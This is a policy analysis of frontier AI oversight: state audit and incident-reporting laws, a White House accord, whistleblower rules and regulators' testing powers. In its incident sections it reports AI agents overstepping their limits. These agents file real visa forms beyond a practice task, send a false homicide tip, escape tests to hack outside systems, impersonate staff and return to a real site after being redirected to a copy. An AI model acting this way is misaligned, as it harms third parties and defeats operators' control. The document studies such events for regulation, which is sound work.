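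Illinois kept an audit requirement in its bill, which passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes large later has 90 days to hire one, so the hypothetical Montreal firm that crossed the revenue threshold on 1 January 2028 would have until 31 March.

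Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins say it covers compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which quotes the clause, says the audit covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini agrees. On the narrower reading, the audit would not cover whether a developer had reported its incidents on time.

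The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor must state in the report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

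Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois emergency agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper notes that no provision gives the state an explicit right to the unredacted report. Under a bill in the New York State Senate, state officials could inspect the unredacted report on request, and the verifier would publish the summary instead of the developer.

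### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Federal policy on outside audits relies on a promise made in a two-page accord, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has its own safety framework and a testing agreement with the government, did not sign.

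The accord describes four layers of protection. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

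| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Large frontier developers operating in Illinois | Six signatories |
| Outside auditor's task | Check compliance with the company's framework and assess its internal controls | Assess whether the company's safety controls work |
| Recipients of the findings | The public and two state offices, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
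| Start | 1 January 2028 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Legal force | The attorney general can sue | None |

The accord goes further than Illinois in one respect, because it calls for auditors to judge whether a company's controls work, not just whether the company follows its framework. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass a compliance audit, but an auditor judging the controls might still find fault. Mascellino describes no duty to publish the findings or show them to the government, however, so outsiders may never learn whether an audit took place.

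Nothing enforces the accord. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. State law could give some of the measures force sooner. SB 53 would require a large developer to carry out an outside audit if it had promised one in its California framework.

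Days before the signing, senators proposed a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### An industry regulator

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency official, expects this to lead to a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which companies in an industry write and apply their own rules. He predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (October 2026) that the Super Intelligence Force will quietly approve one. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, when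 he headed the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Nguyen thinks that self-regulation can work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. On their own, the companies would probably measure only a few things, such as their models' dangerous skills in hacking and biology and how controllable the models are. Nguyen would bring in a national laboratory to represent the concerns of security agencies, and a group chosen by civil society to raise harms such as those to children. Banks and hospitals that use AI would join as members. If the companies rejected advice from these groups, the groups could object in public or appeal to a government overseer.

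Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and the public-interest directors on its board. FINRA also has legal backing that an AI body would lack. Stockbrokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A developer could leave a voluntary AI body that criticised it. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether such a body needs new legislation to back it.

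### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can see whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run, whereas an auditor visits once a year and a regulator reads what the company sends. California's general labour law already barred employers from punishing workers who report lawbreaking to the authorities or a manager. SB 53 made it illegal for a company not to follow its published framework, so the labour law now protects any employee who reports a skipped test.

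SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. These "covered" employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the authority to deal with the problem.

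Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and tell the board about reports every quarter. The channel could matter more than protection from dismissal, because it lets an employee raise a doubt early without first deciding to go to the government.

The Institute for Law & AI finds several gaps in the law's protection of whistleblowers. It is unclear which employees outside the safety team are covered. The law protects neither the staff of outside evaluators nor contractors, whom developers often hire to try to make models misbehave. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. A safety researcher who reports to the attorney general that a model could injure 40 people in one incident is not protected if the company has broken no law.

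The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A private lawsuit is the larger deterrent, because the employee can seek damages, legal fees and a court order, and the employer bears much of the burden of proof.

Illinois adopted similar protections, and its law also amends the state's general whistleblower statute. DLA Piper notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of public danger, so the omission matters less.

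### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Companies that operate nationwide complain that they must satisfy several states' requirements at once, and Levi and colleagues call the result a patchwork. Illinois enacted its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. The technology lobby also fought the bill, although NYU Stern reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

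The three laws are similar enough to weaken the complaint. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes until the audits begin, and Crowell & Moring considers the three laws together essentially a national framework. Illinois can also let a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead. The heaviest costs fall only on large developers, which also share the Illinois agency's running costs. The audit is still an added expense, and because few firms have both audit experience and knowledge of frontier models, the first auditors may be able to charge a lot.

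Developers have good reason to hide details of their security or of how a model could help make a weapon, and all three states let them redact published documents. But the developer initially decides what to remove, and in Illinois the officials who would need to challenge that decision receive only the redacted audit. Letting officials inspect the full report in confidence, as the New York bill proposes, would still protect trade secrets from competitors.

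Critics of the laws also object that companies write the standards they have to meet. In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that developers have most of the technical expertise and that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy. They say a state should therefore let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to check it. They concede that California still needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports. Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the field well but are not detached from it.

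Their argument depends on the checking, and an audit against a company's own framework is a weak check if the company keeps loosening the framework. Zhu notes that an auditor who works only from the current text will treat every unannounced change as the new baseline. Illinois could reduce this problem by having auditors compare each framework with the previous year's.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending a client it hopes to keep. Illinois bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but accountants need a licence, which they can lose. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*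 criticizes Illinois for requiring only competence and independence, with no licence, registry or disciplinary board.

According to DLA Piper, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, though the developers would still hire them. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

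## Incident reports: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Routine reports and audits show officials how a developer manages risk in general. An incident report describes one event, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, and is most useful if it arrives while somebody can still limit the damage.

Any reporting rule has to specify what triggers a report, how long the developer has to file it, who receives it, what it must contain and what happens next. The trigger matters most, because a developer doesn't have to report anything that falls outside it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own definition, which covers both events that caused harm and near misses that could have, is much broader than what the laws on frontier models cover.

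### What triggers a report

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test meant to provoke it does not count.

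A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an agent breaks into a bank, copies its customer records and does $20 million of damage, the developer does not have to report it unless someone gets hurt or the deception clause applies. That clause is the only one that covers an event without harm, and the developer has to judge whether the model was deceptive and whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

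New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and no AI "breakout" so far has clearly met it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a comparison from the Center for European Policy Analysis. California officials said the law did not require a report even when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation GovAI published that September.

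The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition is broader than California's. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and the patient dies, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would not be a critical safety incident in California, because nobody tampered with the weights or lost control of the model.

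In Europe, too, it is unclear whether a break-in that hurts nobody must be reported. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, though it remains unclear whether it had to.

An event can be reportable even if it injures no one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before release, explaining why their system is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. For example, if a company had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet during tests, it would have to report a single visit to a live website. The drawback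 is that a developer could reduce its reporting by making fewer or weaker claims.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| Law | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's new office in the Department of Financial Services |
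| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the act |

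In California and under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

California's 24-hour rule also has an odd gap, because it applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer learns that its agent has gained access to a chemical plant's controls and could open a valve. People might die within hours, but until someone is hurt, the event probably qualifies only if the model has also deceived the developer.

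California requires the developer's report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description of it and whether internal use was involved. The developer can amend the report later. A signatory to the EU code must also cover the chain of events, the harm, its response and the root cause. It first reports what it knows, then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

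Reporting in stages answers one of the industry's complaints. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a deadline too short for proper analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports". That would be a strong objection if the first report had to explain the cause, but a developer can usually say within three days that an agent got into somebody's server, even if it needs two months to work out why.

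*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it gets from developers and, starting on 1 January 2027, to report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the first of these annual reports may contain little.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

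On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a much wider definition in voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers AI agents that exceed their instructions. It defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Those limits can be implicit. The definition doesn't require that anyone be hurt or that anyone outside the company be affected.

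An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. It may still be a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its data. A control incident is caused by the AI system itself and may not involve an attack on a computer system or its data. For example, an agent might make an unauthorized payment, write to strangers or move machinery it was supposed to leave alone.

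A control near miss is an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find a password that would let it out of its test environment, but a monitor stops it just before it logs in.

The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on agents; 2. Trained staff and a plan for responding |
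| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

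Much of the agencies' advice on preparation is ordinary computer security applied to AI agents with inside access. An operator should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits clearly, and where possible let it connect only to approved addresses. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigured systems. They also recommend a quick way to cut an agent off, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report an agent on their systems.

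After an incident, the developer should be able to reconstruct what its agents did from logs that nobody can alter undetected. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the developer should then analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. The government offers channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

The definition does not make clear which actions count as "significant". The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work and, for now, advise each organisation to set its own criteria. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the guidance is also mainly about training and evaluation, especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, so a bank that buys and uses an agent is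 a secondary audience, although its agent could cause the same kind of incident.

NIST is working separately on the wider problem of managing AI incidents, and held a workshop on it in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating its general guidelines on computer incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users divide responsibility.

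California law could give the federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least as strict.

### Three incidents

The most useful way to compare these definitions is to apply them to things that have happened.

In the first case, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

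Anthropic also disclosed at the same time that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then did so by emailing a general public inbox. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) dates the breach to June and the notice to September, so OpenAI would have discovered the breach around August.

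The table applies each definition as if all the rules had been in force at the time and covered the models involved.

| | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | May and August 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Developer detects it | By early October | Late September | About August |
| Developer notifies the authority | By early October | Early October | September |
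| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | No | No | No |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | No | No | Doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (EU code) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably |
| Control incident (US guidance) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Control near miss (US guidance) | No | Only if too minor to be an incident | No |
| Harm or near miss (Wei and Heim) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

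None of the three is known to have killed or injured anyone, and nothing published about them suggests the kind of deception described in California's fourth clause, so the state laws would not have required a report. Whether European law would have required one for Medicare depends on whether one follows the act's list of harms or the broader view that a serious hack is enough.

The visa case fits the federal definition well. The operator had limited the task to a practice form, and the model went beyond that limit without being told to. The guidance recommends a list of approved addresses, which would have blocked this unless the State Department's site was on it. For the police tip, it is unclear whether a single false message is "significant", though a false accusation could matter a great deal if detectives acted on it.

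A shorter legal deadline would have made very little difference in Philadelphia. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip but much less time to pass the news on, so it would probably have met California's 15-day deadline. The case called for better monitoring. OpenAI's month of silence after discovering the Medicare breach would have broken every fixed deadline in the three state laws and the EU code, had any of them applied. OpenAI has apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

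The Medicare case also raises the question of who should be told. A report to an office in Sacramento or Brussels does not help an agency in Canberra secure its website. The federal guidance addresses this by treating coordination with affected parties and notification of the government as separate practices.

According to Information Age, Australia's prime minister said the incident had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", and the government was planning a crackdown on AI in response.

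### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The visa applications were the first case for the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump formed at the end of September 2026. Its leaders responded in October by telling AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. They said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

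They threatened companies that stayed silent with consequences that Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, describes as "unspecified". The demand does not appear to rest on any general duty to report. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found in September that no single federal law was aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that there was no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly. Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty at the end of November. Some incidents can fall under other laws, such as those on leaks of personal data.

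The demand is therefore best read as a warning about how the administration might use its existing powers. The administration had recently embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had also raised the threat of legal action over unsafe AI products. A company that values its relations with the White House may comply without asking which statute applies, but a regulator cannot fine it merely for ignoring a statement by the task force.

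The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. This fits the vice president's remarks in September praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

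At the October meeting, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering and one of the Force's vice chairs, to design a reporting process. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. That scope is wider than the federal guidance, since a jailbreak is something a user does to a model. On 12 November Michael spoke about progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Developers still do not know whether the system will be compulsory or how it will fit with the state laws.

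### GovAI's recommendations

In GovAI's brief, Zaheed Kara notes that several places already had reporting rules in 2026, but the public did not learn of that year's incidents through them. The news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements. Kara concludes that the rules have gaps in both revealing incidents and ensuring that anyone learns from them.

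Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would also require developers to report near misses, and incidents that a model causes during training, evaluation or internal use. SB 53 already covers internal use in principle, but its harm threshold is so high that this has had little effect. Under GovAI's recommendations, developers would probably have had to report all three of the incidents above.

Other proposals would make incidents easier to reconstruct by having lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. Attribution matters because the owner of a website sees only a visitor behaving strangely, and the reporting deadline doesn't start if neither the owner nor the developer can tell whose agent it was.

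Kara also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, officials would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. The EU requires neither independent investigations nor routine sharing of lessons. Finally, Kara recommends piloting safe harbours, which would reduce the penalties companies face for what they disclose, to encourage them to report early and candidly.

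Unlike GovAI, the Frontier Model Forum wants the sharing of near misses to be voluntary. It favors narrow definitions of reportable incidents, tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. It thinks broad definitions would give officials too many reports and make the serious ones harder to find.

The point about volume is fair. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 tried something that a control blocked, there would be 100 possible near misses every day, most of them trivial. But voluntary disclosure has a poor record. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment.

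A reporting rule could meet both concerns by requiring individual reports only for near misses above a certain severity, and periodic totals for the rest. Officials would then see whether blocked escapes were becoming more common without reading about each one. The rule would need a shared severity scale, which does not yet exist.

### Reports from outside the large developers

GovAI's proposals still depend heavily on what developers know and preserve. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this reliance misses a growing share of the risk. The paper summarizes their memo on New York's RAISE Act, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a Cornell University research group that has studied the behaviour of algorithms for over a decade.

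Their main criticism is that the computing power used to train a model does not show what an agent built on it can do. They would judge risk by how autonomously an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Such an attack does not require a large company's involvement, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies.

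Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They also call for incident report standards, cheaper ways to file reports, and firm rules on conflicts of interest, since the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Part of their summary of the act describes an earlier version, but the differences do not affect their argument.

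California's reporting duty falls on the developer of a model, so a firm that only evaluates the model has no duty to report an incident, even if its test injures someone. Trajectory Labs, a small firm of this kind, had an incident in October 2026 after it gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into its database, and impersonated its staff by name. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts of the incident, though no regulator had asked for them.

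Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. That is a reasonable guess from a single case, though Neely admits that both also had reputational reasons to be open. This pressure would not work where the victim never notices the incident.

The public can also report incidents. In a 2024 paper, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described "citizen reporting", in which ordinary people, journalists and watchdog groups report incidents to an independent body. The paper found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents this way. California has since adopted a version of the idea, letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, although the office must review only the reports that come from developers. The narrow definition that applies to Anthropic's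 reports would also apply to a member of the public who reported the false police tip or the visa applications.

### Candid reports as evidence in court

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will stop sharing information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It adds that if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report, companies will "rationally limit what they share".

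The fear is plausible, but the legal danger varies. When an agent breaks into a computer by itself, prosecutors would struggle to convict its developer under the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intentional access. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies are for the most part not responsible for such hacks. The danger grows if break-ins recur. A report of the first may help the company by showing that nobody expected it, but by the fourth, the earlier reports would help prove that the company knew about the problem and carried on, which is arguably why a court should see them.

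California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from asking a court to order a company to hand over its copy.

Safe harbours are meant to remove the fear more directly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed them to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. American aviation has had a version since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Unlike a pilot, though, a developer may profit from the risk it is reporting.

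The White House moved towards a safe harbour on 12 November 2026, but accounts of what it did differ. Eastland, citing an administration official who asked not to be named because the meeting was private, writes that task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Reuters relied on a statement from an administration spokesperson, which is the nearest thing to a primary source. According to the statement, officials had discussed ways for providers of critical infrastructure to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

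Both accounts could be accurate, but the protections they describe would cover different companies. A bank that reports an attack by an AI agent is a victim, whereas the agent's developer may be at fault. Neither report cites a written order, and according to Eastland, the agencies received a recommendation, so a developer would take a risk by admitting fault. Even if every federal agency followed the recommendation, state attorneys general and injured customers could still sue.

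Companies may also lose the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act supports the sharing of information about digital threats between businesses and the government, and it protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance laws. Reuters reported in November that the act would expire in December.

A safe harbour mainly disadvantages the people an incident harms. Suppose an agent deletes patient records at a hospital, and its developer reports this within a day. If the safe harbour bars lawsuits, the hospital pays for the damage. If it only keeps the report out of court, the hospital can still sue, but it may struggle to prove its case without the developer's logs. A safe harbour limited to regulators' fines doesn't affect the hospital's claim, but it does less to reassure the company's lawyers. A safe harbour for near misses is much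 easier to defend, since nobody has a loss to recover and officials would otherwise probably not hear about them.

A company might also report a problem just to gain protection and then fail to fix it. Lawmakers could discourage this by withdrawing protection from companies that report late, leave out important facts or repeat the same failure. IAPS proposes combining safe harbours with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

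Some in Congress want to increase developers' liability instead. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If the bill passed without an exception for incident reports, companies would have more to lose by writing candid reports.

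## Powers to demand documents, test models and enter premises

Companies write their own incident reports, so an official who doubts one needs a way to get the evidence behind it. The weakest power is to ask for information, which the company may decline to provide. Stronger powers let officials compel the company to hand over documents, require it to open its model to testers, enter its offices, or keep staff there permanently.

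| Rung | Who can use it now | What sets it off | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Any government; Japan's AI law stops here | Nothing in particular | Decline |
| Order to produce documents | EU AI Office, Chinese regulators, South Korea's science ministry, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Routine supervision in the EU and China; a suspected breach or a complaint in South Korea; an approved investigation or study in the US | In the EU, challenge any fine in court; in the US, ask the FTC to narrow the demand, then make it go to a judge |
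| Access to the model | EU AI Office | Documents that leave compliance in doubt, or a systemic risk | Challenge any fine in court |
| Entry to premises | South Korea's science ministry; national authorities in the EU, for AI systems | A suspected breach or a complaint in South Korea; product checks in the EU | In South Korea, ask for a postponement; in the EU, go to the national courts |
| Officials stationed inside | Nobody, under the AI laws covered here | | |

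American officials have to rely mostly on general law. When the FTC investigates a possible unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony. A company can petition the commission to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. Congress designed both powers to obtain documents and answers, long before regulators needed to test AI models.

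California's SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect developers, although the attorney general can sue them and has ordinary subpoena powers. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint in June 2026 that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. The law firm Haug Partners, in *AI Regulation in Development?*, suspects that the president cannot compel developers to join the voluntary testing scheme without new legislation. The most likely counter-argument is the Defense Production Act, which supported the 2024 reporting rule. The act allows inspection of premises and records, but only for national defence purposes, and Congress has to keep renewing it.

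Britain and Australia have no inspectors for frontier models either, though regulators in related fields have powers over some AI companies. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, can make a service test its systems while officials watch the results remotely. This power applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot falls within the act, for instance because it searches the web. Britain's privacy regulator can require a company to admit its staff to check how the company handles personal data. Its Australian counterpart can demand documents, and can enter premises with consent or a warrant. None of these three regulators could use these powers to find out whether a model can design a pathogen.

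### The EU AI Office, step by step

The AI Office now has enforceable powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it can use in cases such as its inquiry into OpenAI. Suppose it doubts that the hypothetical Montreal firm, whose model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train, has properly tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the firm before any formal request, but it doesn't have to. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that the firm already has to keep, along with any other information necessary to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline of the Commission's choosing, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In practice the firm has to comply, because the Commission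 can fine it for ignoring the request.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to make such a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

Article 92 lets the office test a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The office can do this if the documents were not enough to settle whether the firm complies. If a model has systemic risk, as the Montreal firm's does, the office can also test it to investigate that risk, especially after the scientific panel issues a formal warning called a qualified alert. This second ground does not require the office to seek an answer from documents first, so it can test sooner if the danger is pressing.

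The Commission can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model and receive its answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. The request must state reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

The article does not mention model weights. An inspector who read the source code would learn how the software trains and runs the model, but little about what the model can do with a virus sequence, because its abilities are stored in the weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes working directly with the weights. The firm would reply that lawmakers named source code and could have named weights too.

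Article 92 also requires the Commission to set out the conditions for evaluations, and how it will choose and involve outside experts, in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that member states vote on. Much depends on these rules, including whether testers can insist on a version of the model without safeguards and whether they can work on their own computers.

Article 94 gives developers some protection through the procedural rights of EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides against them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The act sets out no separate appeal against a request, so a developer that considers one excessive may have to refuse it, risk the fine and argue its case afterwards.

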